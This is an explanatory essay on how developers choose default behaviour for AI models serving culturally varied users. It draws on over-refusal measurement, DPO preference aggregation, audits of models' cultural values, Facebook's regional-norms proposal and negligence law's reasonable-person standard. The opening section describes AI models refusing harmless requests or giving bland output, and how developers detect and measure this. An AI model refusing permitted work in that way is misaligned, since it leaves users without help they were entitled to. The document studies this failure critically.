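Caution remains a good default for actions that are hard to reverse, as long as the assistant can check with the user soon and waiting causes few problems. Deleting files, paying bills and emailing 120 guests usually meet these conditions. Caution also makes sense when the careful version loses almost nothing, as with "Raise your glasses." It is a poor default for drafts, explanations and ordinary conversation, because the user can see what is wrong and change it before it does much harm.

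A cautious default rarely provokes complaints, so developers have to look for its failures. In conversation logs, the signs include users repeating a request with reassurances ("it's only for a wedding"), asking for something warmer, or leaving straight after a refusal. To check for blandness, developers can remove the names from several wedding toasts written by the assistant and ask raters to match each toast to its request. If the raters can't, the assistant probably ignored what the users told it.

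A developer can test for unequal treatment by sending the same harmless request twice, once from someone "proud to be Jewish" and once from someone "proud to be Danish," and comparing the replies. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) uses a similar method. It places a short biography before each factual question, varies the user's education, command of English or country, and counts the questions that a model answers correctly for some users but not others.

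Automated grading is reasonably reliable for measuring over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judging models from different families, which gave very similar over-refusal rates but disagreed much more about which answers were harmful.

Refusal rates are hard to compare mainly because the best current models rarely refuse. Telling a refusal rate of 0.3% from one of 0.6% takes about 7,800 different prompts per group, by the sample-size formula used earlier for failure rates.

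## Following the norms of the most common user

An assistant that follows the norms of the most common kind of user will joke if those users like jokes, so it avoids the blandness of the cautious default. But the developer has to specify a population, because the most common kind of user differs from one population to another.

### Most common among whom

The table below uses the three groups from the worked example, whose favorites are the joking toast (A), the warm toast (B) and the formal toast (C). The shares are invented.

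| Population | Group A | Group B | Group C | Toast selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 50% | 30% | 20% | Joking |
| Users in one region | 10% | 35% | 55% | Formal |
| Paying users | 40% | 45% | 15% | Warm |
| Raters hired to judge responses | 30% | 45% | 25% | Warm |
| Authors of the training text | 75% | 15% | 10% | Joking |

Counting all users treats everyone equally, but then everyone gets the manners of the largest market. Counting only paying users makes commercial sense, though it ignores people who can't afford a subscription. Few developers would deliberately choose raters or the people who wrote the training text, but both groups still shape a model's manners when the developer sets no default, because the model learns from them.

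On any yes-or-no question, separate defaults for each region suit at least as many people as a single default, because each region gets whichever option suits more of its own users. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users live in a region where 90% welcome teasing, and the other 400 live in two regions where 40% do. If the assistant teases everyone by default, that suits 700 people. If it teases users in the first region and is gentle with users in the other two, that suits 540 people in the first and 240 in the others, for a total of 780.

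That result depends on the developer having enough data to identify each region's majority. A guest list may also include people from more than one region. OpenAI's limit on localization would also apply in its own products.

### The case for the rule

If each user whom the default doesn't suit has to correct it once, the default that suits the most users causes the fewest corrections. For example, a default that suits 70 of every 100 users causes 30 corrections. This is a strong reason to follow the most common user's norms in choices such as spelling, date formats and units, where all mistakes are about equally inconvenient and users can fix them in a few words.

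Following the most common user's norms also makes the assistant fairly predictable. People usually know what is customary where they live, so they can guess what the assistant will do and ask for something else if they want it. Guessing is harder for newcomers and for anyone who doesn't know which population the developer counted.

The argument from corrections is weaker when some mistakes are worse than others, which is why the joking toast needed a majority of about 71% to have the highest expected value. The worst mistakes do less harm when users can easily override the default. If members of group C read the draft and replace it with one short request, they lose a few seconds instead of the 6 points they would otherwise lose from the joking toast.

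### Facebook's plan for regional majorities

In an open letter in February 2017, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed applying this rule region by region. Facebook would ask each user where they draw the line on nudity, violence, graphic content and profanity. Anyone who didn't answer would get "whatever the majority of people in your region selected, like a referendum." Facebook would take a post down only if it went beyond the most permissive setting or broke Facebook's remaining standards or local law. It would hide other posts or add a warning for users whose settings excluded them.

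Zuckerberg argued that people in California were badly placed to identify norms around the world, and that a single set of standards was becoming less feasible for almost two billion users. Europeans, for example, complained more often when Facebook removed nude images. Opinions also differ within a culture, so his plan let people choose their own settings and used the regional majority's choice only for those who had not chosen any.

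TechCentral, a South African technology site, objected that most users wouldn't bother with the settings and would accept the majority's standard, so it matters who votes. Suppose 150 of a region's 1,000 users answer the question and 90 of them choose the permissive setting. If 600 of the 850 who didn't answer would have chosen the strict one, the region gets a permissive default although 660 of its 1,000 users prefer a strict one. Zuckerberg planned to repeat the questions periodically to increase participation, which would reduce this problem but probably not remove it.

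When a question has three or more possible answers, the most common one may fall short of a majority. Suppose 40% of users want the strictest of three settings, 25% the middle one and 35% the loosest. The strictest setting is the most common choice, but 60% of users want something looser. If users at each end prefer the middle setting to the opposite end, the middle one would beat the strictest by 60 to 40 and the loosest by 65 to 35. For settings that run from strict to loose, a developer may therefore do better with the median choice than with the most common one.

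Facebook seems never to have adopted the regional default. In a November 2018 note, reproduced in documents from the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020), Zuckerberg announced a different first control, which would show people less content that came close to breaking the rules and would be on by default. More flexible standards for nudity might follow over time, but Facebook wouldn't consider allowing more content until its AI could reliably remove it for everyone who didn't want to see it. On a press call the same day (Facebook, 2018), he said that flexible standards were "down the line."

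Slides from Facebook (2019) show that the company still handled nudity with one rule and a list of exceptions. They mention Indoni, a South African women's heritage group that had protested outside the company's offices against "imperialist censorship." A regional default could have eased this sort of conflict.

Personal settings arrived in a reduced form. Facebook's *Introducing Sensitive Content Control* (2021) announced a setting with three levels for some sensitive content on Instagram: Allow, Limit and Limit Even More. According to Social Media Today, the middle level was the default for all users, wherever they lived. The company, now called Meta, later gave teenagers a stricter "13+" default, which they can't loosen without a parent's permission. Meta thus varied its default by age, not by regional majority.

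Zuckerberg's technical reason for waiting applies less to an AI assistant. Facebook has to recognize nudity in billions of posts by strangers before it can hide those posts from the right people, whereas an assistant writes its own responses and can leave out the joke. Both still have to decide who votes and where a region ends.

### A typical user who barely exists

Suppose a developer sets ten defaults, each of which suits 70% of users, and that a user's view on one question says nothing about their view on another. The share of users who hold all ten majority views is:

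0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%

The other 97.2% disagree with at least one default, and users disagree with three on average. Users who hold every majority view are still the most common kind, because each combination with exactly one minority view accounts for only 0.7⁹ × 0.3, or about 1.2% of users. The most common kind of user can therefore be extremely rare. If each default suited 90% of users, about 35% would hold every majority view.

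The US Air Force encountered the same problem with body measurements. *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952) examined ten measurements of 4,063 Air Force personnel and found nobody who was average on all ten. *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022) applied an updated version of the method to two other databases and aimed to count the middle 25% to 30% of people as average on each measurement. With a band of 30% and ten independent measurements, about 6 people in a million would be average on everything. The true figure would be higher because real body measurements are related; tall people, for example, tend to have long arms. Norms that 70% of people share are much broader than Daniels's bands, which is why the calculation for manners leaves 2.8% of users rather than almost none.

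Choosing each element of a toast by majority preference can also produce a toast that suits nobody. Suppose a third of users want a joke and a blessing, a third want a joke and a tribute to the grandparents, and a third want a blessing and a tribute. Two-thirds of users want each element, so the assistant includes all three. Every user then gets one element they didn't want, and two minutes is short for all three. Developers can avoid this by asking people to judge whole toasts, at least when elements compete for space or affect each other's tone.

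### What pooled preference training computes

Developers often train a model on raters' choices between pairs of responses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a study of training one model for several types of user, shows that the model can fail to learn what most raters like best when the data doesn't record each rater's type. The paper analyzes direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that adjusts the model directly to fit the raters' choices.

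*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* adapts an earlier result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell to show that, with enough data, DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative. A response can therefore score well if nearly all raters prefer it to weak alternatives, even if few of them like it best.

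Suppose group A makes up 60% of raters, group B 24% and group C 16%, and that every rater always picks the toast with the higher net value in the worked example. Each cell shows the percentage of raters who prefer the row's toast to the column's.

| Toast | Over joking | Over warm | Over formal | Over template | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joking | – | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60.0 |
| Warm | 40 | – | 84 | 100 | 74.7 |
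| Formal | 40 | 16 | – | 40 | 32.0 |
| Template | 40 | 0 | 60 | – | 33.3 |

The warm toast has the highest average rating, although 60% of raters like the joking one best. The joking toast would have the highest average only if Group A made up more than 72% of raters.

The result also depends on which alternatives the developer shows the raters. If the raters compare only the joking and warm toasts, the joking one wins 60 to 40. If the developer adds the template, the warm toast's average rises to 70 while the joking toast's stays at 60. The template changes the winner although no rater prefers it to the warm toast. In one of the paper's examples, raising one response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% is enough to reverse DPO's ranking of two other responses. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix this.

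The compromise works well enough for the wedding users because the warm toast also has the highest expected value. But a compromise can be worse than either extreme. The paper describes three equally common types of user. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, yet DPO favors medium summaries.

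The same thing happened with real survey answers from 5,101 Americans about how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. The researchers estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning favored each of the four possible answers. The Borda count ranked first an answer that was only every group's second or third preference. Averaging across users instead ranked "not at all likely" first, the Republicans' first preference.

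A developer can't recover that average from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. The paper shows that the developer can partly correct the training if each comparison comes with just one other by the same person. Anyone who commissions ratings should therefore record which comparisons came from the same rater.

### Whether real defaults match a majority

Commercial models also learn from written principles and other kinds of training, so the Borda result doesn't show what their defaults are. Researchers have tried to identify these defaults by comparing models' answers with survey responses.

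Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to advise users in ten countries on ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage without emotional connection and a job abroad offered to an eldest child. Two other AI models scored the 840 pieces of advice from 1, strongly collectivist, to 5, strongly individualist. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than a benchmark drawn from the World Values Survey. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points more collectivist than the benchmark.

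The benchmark is doubtful, though. It puts China at exactly 1 and Mexico at exactly 5 on deference to authority, but national averages hardly ever reach the ends of an answer scale. The audit also seems to use the wrong survey questions for some topics. In the survey's questionnaire, the question it uses for attitudes to divorce (Q45) is about respect for authority, and the one it uses for deference (Q71) is about confidence in the government. The gaps are therefore poor evidence of how far the advice departs from local opinion.

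The scores for the advice itself don't depend on the benchmark. They averaged about 3, the midpoint, for users in India, and between 3.5 and 4.3 for users in China, Russia, Brazil, South Korea and Mexico. One judge also scored how strongly the advice favored personal autonomy, and the average was about 4.6 out of 5. The models' advice thus favored individual choice in most countries, but it varied by country. Ten dilemmas are a small sample, and the AI judges may themselves be biased toward individual choice.

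In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 55 World Values Survey questions, chosen because countries disagree most on them. Claude's answers correlated most closely with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th at 0.77, which fits the earlier finding that models' answers with no society named were not especially close to Americans' answers. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's answers fell outside the range of all 90 national averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02.

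An answer can fall outside the range of national averages and still match the majority in some country. One question, about having drug addicts as neighbors, allows only two answers, scored 1 and 2. Claude gave a 2, and the highest national average was 1.64. About 64% of people in that country therefore also gave a 2, so Claude agreed with the majority there even though its answer was above the average of all 90 countries in the study. Other answers are harder to explain this way. On income equality, Claude chose 2 on a ten-point scale, while national averages ran from 4.37 to 9.37.

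Pourdavood suggests that Anthropic's written principles lead Claude to choose answers at the ends of the scale. A model that always picks the least discriminatory response will choose maximum tolerance, whatever most people think. The study can't separate the effect of these principles from that of the training text. Anthropic might also keep some of these values even if it knew most users disagreed. Whatever the cause, Claude's answers don't look like an attempt to follow the norms of the most common user in any country.

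An assistant's manners can also vary by language without anyone having decided that they should. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analyzed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. After controlling for task, topic and the values users expressed, it found that Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore get different impressions of its quality. Anthropic doesn't yet know what causes the differences, or which of them users want. A developer who wants the default to follow the most common user's norms has to measure those norms and set the default to match, because a model is unlikely to do so unaided.

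### When the same people always lose

In the calculation with ten norms, views on different questions were unrelated. In practice they often go together, as in groups B and C, which both avoid alcohol and dislike teasing. Suppose the link is perfect, so that 700 of 1,000 users hold all ten majority views and the other 300 hold none. Most users then share the modal user's norms, but the default is wrong for the same 300 people on all ten questions.

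Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users and ten defaults, and 300 users disagree with each default, for a total of 3,000 mismatches. If users' views on the defaults are unrelated, users disagree with three defaults on average, and only about 1% disagree with seven or more. If their views are perfectly linked, 700 users have nothing to correct and the other 300 have to correct all ten defaults. The argument that defaults based on the most common norms cause the fewest corrections applies equally to both cases, because the total is the same.

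Defenders of the rule can reply that users in the minority can override the default. This reply is stronger if overrides last. Someone who asks for 40 pieces of writing a year and corrects the same three things in each gives 120 instructions, or only three if preferences are saved. The most common user gives none either way. Saved preferences therefore make the burden small for people who know about them and use them. Many won't, as TechCentral predicted for Facebook.

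An override also has to change the assistant's behavior. A user can say "no alcohol" without mentioning a religion, and the assistant can easily follow it. The assumptions behind personal advice are harder to override, and hints may not be enough. Pourdavood rewrote the survey questions as requests for advice and added the sentence "I'm writing to you from" followed by one of 12 countries. In three-quarters of the comparisons with survey data, the position implied by the advice didn't change. When it did change, it moved toward the country's average only 60% of the time. Claude explicitly deferred to the user's own culture or values in 3.5% of responses.

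Jeripity Venkata found larger shifts. When a prompt was already in the local language, adding the country's name lowered the average individualism score from 4.05 to 3.52 for Mexico and from 3.95 to 3.50 for China. It made almost no difference for Russia and slightly raised the score for Brazil. Neither study tested a direct instruction, such as "assume that my parents' wishes count for a lot," which might work much better than a place name.

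Overrides can also mislead the developer about what users want. Suppose 55% of users prefer the default and 45% don't, but only a third of the dissatisfied users change the setting. Then 85% of users will still have the default. A developer who assumes they all chose it will think the minority is a third of its real size, and may cut costs by removing the option to change the setting. To avoid this, the developer should count only active choices and survey some of the people who never made one.

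The reply works best for drafts, when the user can see a lasting setting and the model reliably obeys it. It doesn't help wedding guests, who never see the setting, or users whose assistant has already sent the email. Before adopting the most common user's norms as defaults, a developer can list all the defaults and count how many each norm group would want to change. If one group would change nearly everything, the developer could offer that group's preferences as a single saved option, so its members don't have to correct each default separately.

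## Applying the reasonable-person standard

The reasonable-person standard comes from negligence law, which determines when people must pay for harm they caused unintentionally. Courts accept common practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but not as proof. A developer who adopts the standard can therefore depart from the norms of the most common kind of user when following them would be careless toward someone else.

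### How courts decide what care is due

In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a farmer had built a haystack near the edge of his land. Badly stacked hay can heat up and catch fire by itself, and for five weeks people warned him that this stack might. He answered that "he would chance it." The stack caught fire, and the fire destroyed two of his neighbor's cottages. His lawyer argued that he had honestly used his best judgment and shouldn't have to pay for "not possessing the highest order of intelligence." The judges disagreed, reasoning that people's judgment varies as much as the length of their feet, so a standard that varied with it would be no rule at all. They asked instead what a person of ordinary prudence would have done.

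By the same reasoning, a developer can't defend a tasteless toast by saying that it was the best the model could write, or that everyone on the team found it funny.

*United States v. Carroll Towing*, decided in 1947, offers a way to work out how much care is enough. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the bargee, the employee who looked after it, was ashore. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the injury it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

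B < P × L

Hand added that the risk depends on time and place, since a barge is more likely to break away in a storm or a crowded harbor. He also considered the burden on the bargee, who has to go ashore sometimes.

For an assistant, B is mainly the usefulness lost by responding more carefully, P is the chance that the response breaks somebody's norms, and L is the offense caused if it does. The cost-of-care test, used to select the warm toast in the worked example, applies this formula to each increase in care.

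Lawyers treat the formula as a guide. According to *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025), the American Law Institute's current summary of negligence law lists Hand's three factors but doesn't adopt his inequality, and judges rarely mention it to juries. The formula also has two weaknesses for a developer. Offense has no market price, so the developer has to decide how much usefulness to give up to avoid a point of offense. The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. If a change of wording would burden each of 1,000 users by 0.1 points and spare ten people 9 points of harm each, the total burden is 100 and the expected harm is 90, so the formula doesn't require the change.

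Hand also limited the defense that everyone else does the same. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have let them avoid. Few tug companies supplied radios, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A developer whose assistant puts champagne in every toast therefore can't defend that default by saying that rival assistants do it too.

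### A reasonable user and a reasonable assistant

A developer can apply the word "reasonable" to the user or to the assistant. Imagining a reasonable user helps in guessing what the actual user wants. OpenAI, for example, tells its models to assume the user has the goals of an "average, reasonable" person. Comparing the assistant with a reasonable one tests whether it took due care toward people unlike the typical user, including anyone the user will show the response to. Negligence law supports applying the standard to the assistant, because courts judge the conduct of whoever might have caused the harm.

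Suppose a manager types "Write an email inviting my team of 12 to drinks on Friday to celebrate the launch." A reasonable assistant would mention that there will be food and soft drinks, and would avoid phrases like "no excuses." Many managers would be happy with a short, cheerful line such as "First round's on me, no excuses!", and it is a good guess at what a reasonable user has in mind. But the team may include a Muslim who doesn't drink, someone in recovery who hasn't told anyone at work, and a father who collects his daughter at six, and "no excuses" from their boss would put pressure on all three.

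Suppose the change reduces usefulness to the manager by 0.5 points, one person in ten avoids alcohol, and the original wording does 4 points of harm to each such person. A team of 12 includes 1.2 of them on average, so the change prevents an expected 4.8 points of harm, and due care requires it. A developer who considered only the manager would see no harm to prevent, because someone who proposes drinks presumably doesn't mind them.

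The two approaches can also disagree when nobody but the user will read the response. If someone asks how to unwind after work, "a glass of wine" is a decent guess at what many people would like to hear, but it is a careless suggestion to make to a recovering alcoholic. Other users lose very little if the assistant suggests a walk or a bath instead.

The care a person owes depends partly on their expertise. Tobia and colleagues quote principles, drafted by scholars who hope to harmonize European tort law, under which the required standard reflects the skill expected of the person acting. A best man can plausibly say it never occurred to him that some guests might not drink, but that excuse is weak for the developer of a model trained on descriptions of weddings from much of the world.

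### Which personal traits courts include

The reasonable person can share more or fewer traits with the person in the case. Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg note in *How to make a reasonable person* that many American courts adjust the standard for physical disabilities and professional experience, but not necessarily for age, gender, culture or psychological condition.

The leading English and Australian cases concern provocation, a defense that reduced murder to manslaughter if the victim's behavior could have made an ordinary person lose self-control. In *DPP v Camplin* (1978), a 15-year-old boy had killed a man who, according to the boy, had raped him and then laughed at him. The trial judge told the jury to compare the boy with a reasonable adult. The House of Lords held that the jury should instead have imagined someone with the self-control of an ordinary person of the boy's age and sex,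 who shared any other characteristics that made the provocation worse for him.

In *Masciantonio v R* (1995), an Italian-born man had killed his son-in-law. The High Court of Australia allowed the jury to consider the man's background when deciding how serious the provocation was to him. But the majority allowed only for age when deciding how much self-control to expect. Justice McHugh would have allowed for ethnic and cultural background too. Otherwise, he argued, courts would judge minorities by the values of the dominant group, and there would be no real equality before the law.

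In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), a federal appeals court judged a sexual harassment complaint from the perspective of a reasonable woman in the recipient's position, because it thought a standard that ignored sex tended to reflect men's experience. Kerry Ellison, who worked for the US tax agency, had complained after a colleague sent her unwanted love letters. The trial court considered his conduct trivial, but the appeals court reversed that decision. It added that employers don't have to accommodate the idiosyncratic concerns of an unusually sensitive employee. Two years later, the Supreme Court used the phrase "reasonable person" instead in another harassment case.

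| Case | Traits that affect how serious the conduct was | Traits that affect how much restraint to expect |
|---|---|---|
| *Camplin* | Any relevant characteristic | Age and sex |
| *Masciantonio*, majority | Any relevant characteristic, including ethnicity | Age |
| *Masciantonio*, McHugh | Any relevant characteristic, including ethnicity | Age, ethnicity and culture |
| *Ellison* | Sex | Not at issue |

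For an assistant, restraint corresponds to the tolerance a developer can expect from people who receive an imperfect response. Under the majority's approach in *Masciantonio*, the developer would measure offense from each group's own point of view but expect the same tolerance from everyone. To find out how much a champagne toast bothers people who avoid alcohol, the developer should ask them, not ask drinkers to imagine it. But every group would have to tolerate some clumsiness, such as a toast that thanks the parents in the wrong order.

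*Ellison* suggests that a group's shared reaction counts but one person's unusual sensitivity doesn't. The court set no minimum size for such a group, so a developer who uses this distinction has to choose one.

Ordinary people disagree about which of a defendant's traits the reasonable person should share. Wu and colleagues showed 50 Americans stories about people whose actions had led to harm, and asked which kind of reasonable person a juror should imagine. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave an average of 68 to a generic reasonable person, 55 to one who shared a demographic trait with the defendant and 52 to one who shared a preference or personality trait. Answers about specific traits clustered at both ends of the scale, so the averages near the middle reflect strong disagreement.

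Support for considering a trait was higher when another group of participants had rated it as relevant to the outcome. In a story about a woman who shot her abusive husband, for example, participants rated her sex as far more relevant than her red hair. A developer could apply the same principle by having the assistant consider religion when a request involves an invitation to drinks, but not when it involves fixing a spreadsheet.

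### Local community standards

American obscenity law gives local opinion a larger role. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court allowed juries to apply their own community's standards when deciding whether material appeals to a prurient interest in sex. Chief Justice Burger wrote that people in Maine or Mississippi need not accept what people in Las Vegas or New York tolerate.

Community standards differ from the modal-user rule because people tolerate many things they wouldn't do themselves. If 20% of people in a town would swear in a wedding speech but 80% wouldn't mind hearing it, swearing doesn't break community standards, even though the modal user wouldn't do it.

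The Court left only part of the obscenity test to local opinion. Under *Miller*, a work with serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value isn't obscene. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Court held that jurors must decide whether a reasonable person would find such value in the work, not whether most people in their community would. A developer could divide the task similarly, using local standards for jokes and swearing but a single standard for whether information is worth giving. A frank answer about contraception would then contain the same information everywhere, though its tone could vary.

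The reasonable-person standard works only if the assistant knows which community it is dealing with. Web publishers had the same difficulty under a 1998 law meant to protect children online. A federal appeals court feared that publishers who couldn't control where people read their pages would have to satisfy the most puritanical community. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that this alone didn't make the law unconstitutional, but the practical problem remains for an assistant that can't tell where its user is.

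### Whether people judge by the average or the ideal

Legal scholars disagree about whether "reasonable" describes what people usually do or what they ought to do. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested what ordinary people mean by the word. In the main experiment, 217 Americans considered 13 quantities that matter in law, such as how long a criminal defendant waits for trial. Some estimated the average amount and some the ideal amount. Others gave the reasonable amount, with or without an explanation of how juries use the idea.

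With or without the explanation, the mean reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 quantities. Chance alone would produce about four. Two smaller experiments, with 48 and 59 participants, used 20 mostly everyday quantities and found the same pattern for 17 and 18 of them. These are some of the results:

| Quantity | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
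| Hours of television a day | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Servings of vegetables a month | 34 | 46 | 68 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Weeks allowed for returning a product | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Hours' notice before a landlord enters | 28 | 32 | 35 |

The average and the ideal had roughly equal influence in the smaller experiments, but the ideal had more in the main one. People therefore seem to regard the reasonable person as somewhat better than average but less than ideal.

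Tobia and colleagues later repeated the test with 2,351 people in ten countries, asking for the average, ideal or legally reasonable value of 33 quantities. In nine countries, the median reasonable value lay between the average and the ideal, or equaled one of them, for at least 85% of the questions. In India the figure was 30%, no better than chance. The Indian answers were odd in other ways too (the ideal share of bullied students was higher than the average share, for example), so the 30% figure may reflect a problem with the survey.

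People in most of these countries combined the average and the ideal in a similar way but arrived at different amounts. Italians thought 20 loud events a year at a football field near a quiet neighborhood was reasonable, while Americans said 10. Germans expected a landlord to give 48 hours' notice, and Americans expected 24. A developer who asks what is reasonable still has to specify whose judgment to use.

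Suppose people in group A say the average wedding toast contains five teasing jokes and the ideal one contains three. They would probably call four reasonable. If people in group C say the average is one and the ideal is none, two jokes would probably seem reasonable to neither group. Some choices have no middle amount. For example, a toast either asks God to bless the couple or doesn't.

Ordinary people's judgments also depart from Hand's formula. Jaeger (2021) gave 99 Americans descriptions of accidents, varying whether 10% or 90% of people in the defendant's position would have taken the precaution the defendant skipped, and whether it was worth its cost. On a 21-point scale, participants rated the defendant about 5 points more negligent when the precaution was common, but only about 1 point more negligent when it was worth its cost, a difference that could be due to chance. The instructions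 mentioned "ordinary care," which may have encouraged people to think about custom, though real jury instructions use similar language.

Law professors also give custom more weight than efficiency. Tobia and colleagues describe a survey of more than 600 law professors in which 84% thought that what is customary should inform judgments of reasonableness, compared with 70% for what is good or fair and 40% for what is efficient. Tobia (2026) concludes in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* that the evidence counts against both cost-benefit analysis and a demanding moral standard as accounts of what ordinary people mean by "reasonable."

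The cost-of-care test is only one reading of the standard, and not the one most people use. If a developer asks raters whether a champagne toast is reasonable, their answers will partly reflect how common such toasts are where they live. The result may then be close to that of the modal-user rule.

### Whether language models reproduce these judgments

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three studies of lay judgment with language models in place of people, collecting nearly 10,000 answers. In about half of the runs, Arbel told the model to answer as a particular person, such as a 61-year-old homeowner with a high school education. Each answer came from a fresh session, so the model couldn't adjust it to fit earlier ones.

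One of the three was Jaeger's experiment. Seven models together judged the defendant 9.7 points more harshly when the precaution was common and 4.4 points more harshly when it was worth its cost. Like people, they gave custom more weight than cost, but both effects were larger than in people. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that gave cost more weight.

In another experiment, a shopper wants reward points and cares little about the product. A clerk lies either about the points or about what the product is. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the shopper but left the shopper's consent more intact. Seven of eight models gave this surprising combination of answers, although their answers indicated much less consent in both cases than people's did.

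The last study was about a hidden fee in a contract. All eight models, like the people surveyed, rated the fee higher on whether a court would enforce it than on whether the customer had truly agreed to it, and lowest on whether it was fair. Five of the models gave ratings closer to those of laypeople than to those of respondents with legal training.

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what tends to matter than at measuring how much it matters. A developer could reasonably ask a model whether mentioning soft drinks makes an invitation more considerate, but shouldn't use its scores to decide whether the remaining offense is acceptable. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now over a year old, so their successors may be better calibrated.

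None of the three studies compared cultures. Arbel warns that models have a "majoritarian bent" and may neglect minority perspectives. This fits the earlier finding that models predict average American judgments well but underestimate differences between societies. An assistant that judges whether a reasonable person would mind a joke is therefore likely to reflect the majority's view.

### Whether the standard is neutral

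Critics have long suspected that judges mistake their own habits for what is reasonable. Arbel quotes the legal scholar Mayo Moran, who says the reasonable person often bears "a rather suspicious similarity to the judge." In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), a judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken seriously a television commercial's offer of a fighter jet for Pepsi points. Arbel asks how a judge alone in chambers could know what the teenagers watching had thought, but doesn't argue that the ruling was wrong.

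Spruill and Lewis (2023) argue in *How Do People Come to Judge What Is "Reasonable"?* that social circumstances shape what people find reasonable. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that people often judge others by what they would have done themselves. Developers may be more prone to this error than judges, because nobody argues on behalf of the other people affected when a developer sets a default. Judges hear from both sides and usually have to publish reasons that a higher court can reject.

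Defenders reply that the critics have confused what is reasonable with what is common. They define reasonable behavior as what a person can justify to the people it affects. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, for example, connects it with terms that everyone could accept as free and equal persons. The legal scholar Gregory Keating stresses reciprocity, meaning that people shouldn't impose risks on others that they wouldn't accept in return. A majority's habits can fail such a test, so a judge who consults only those habits has misapplied the standard.

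The reply works well for the manager's email. People who avoid alcohol can object that "no excuses" makes them either explain something private or disobey their boss. The manager has no comparable reason to keep the phrase, since the gentler wording is nearly as cheerful. The case for "Raise your glasses" is similar. Drinkers visiting a country where people toast with juice wouldn't want the speaker to insist on juice, so they can accept a toast that doesn't insist on champagne.

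A justifiability standard also excludes some complaints that a worst-case offense rule would count. Suppose two men marry, and an uncle objects to any toast that calls them husbands. Even if his offense is intense and sincere, he is asking the speaker to treat their marriage as less real than his own, which the couple could not accept as equals.

Whether to include a blessing in a wedding toast is a much harder question. A devout family can say that a toast without one omits the most important thing about the day, while a secular family can say that nobody should invoke God on their behalf. Each has a reason that the other can understand, and neither asks for special status, so neither default is easier to justify. A developer who still calls one default "the reasonable choice" is probably following their own upbringing, as the critics suspect. The uncle's case carries some of the same risk,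 because he would say that the developer has assumed a modern view of marriage.

The defenders are therefore right that reasonableness need not mean conformity, but their account describes how people should apply the standard. In Tobia and Jaeger's experiments, people gave considerable weight to what is common, so a developer who wants the more demanding version has to ask for it explicitly. For example, the developer can write down the reason for each default, show it to people whom the default doesn't suit, and ask whether they could accept that reason despite preferring something else. If most of them can't, and their objection doesn't deny anyone else equal standing, the default needs a better reason or a change.

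### Who loses under each version

| Version of the standard | Who is likely to lose |
|---|---|
| Reasonable user | Unusual users, and third parties such as guests and colleagues |
| Reasonable assistant, by cost of care | Very small groups, and groups whose reactions the developer didn't foresee |
| Reasonable member of a particular group | People who disagree with their own group, or whom the assistant assigns to the wrong one |
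| Local community standards | Local minorities, newcomers and people at mixed gatherings |
| Justifiability to others | People whose objections the developer dismisses or doesn't understand |

Justifiability may also favor articulate people. A guest who says "I don't drink for religious reasons" gives a reason most developers will recognize. A guest who feels that the grandparents should come first may only be able to say that they always have, and a developer from a less formal family may not see that as a reason.

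Under the cost-of-care test, a group's size can decide whether it gets any protection. Changing the manager's email carries a burden of 0.5 points. If the change helped only one group, and each member would otherwise suffer 4 points of harm, the test would require it only if the group made up more than about 1% of the people invited to such events. If the group made up 1 in 200 of those people, the expected harm in a team of 12 would be 0.24 points, so the test would not require the change. A group that small would qualify only if the harm to each member exceeded about 8 points.

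A developer can avoid some of these losses by assessing each precaution for everyone it helps instead of one group at a time. Soft drinks, for example, suit Muslims, pregnant women, drivers and people in recovery. If five separate groups each made up one in 200 people and faced the same 4 points of harm, the total expected harm would be 1.2 points, more than enough to justify one extra line in the email.

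## Minimizing the worst offense or the worst regret

Rules that minimize the worst outcome ignore group size, so a tiny group, or even one that has no actual members, can have as much influence as half the population. Under a cost-of-care test, by contrast, a group can be too small to justify protecting.

### Wald, Savage and Milnor

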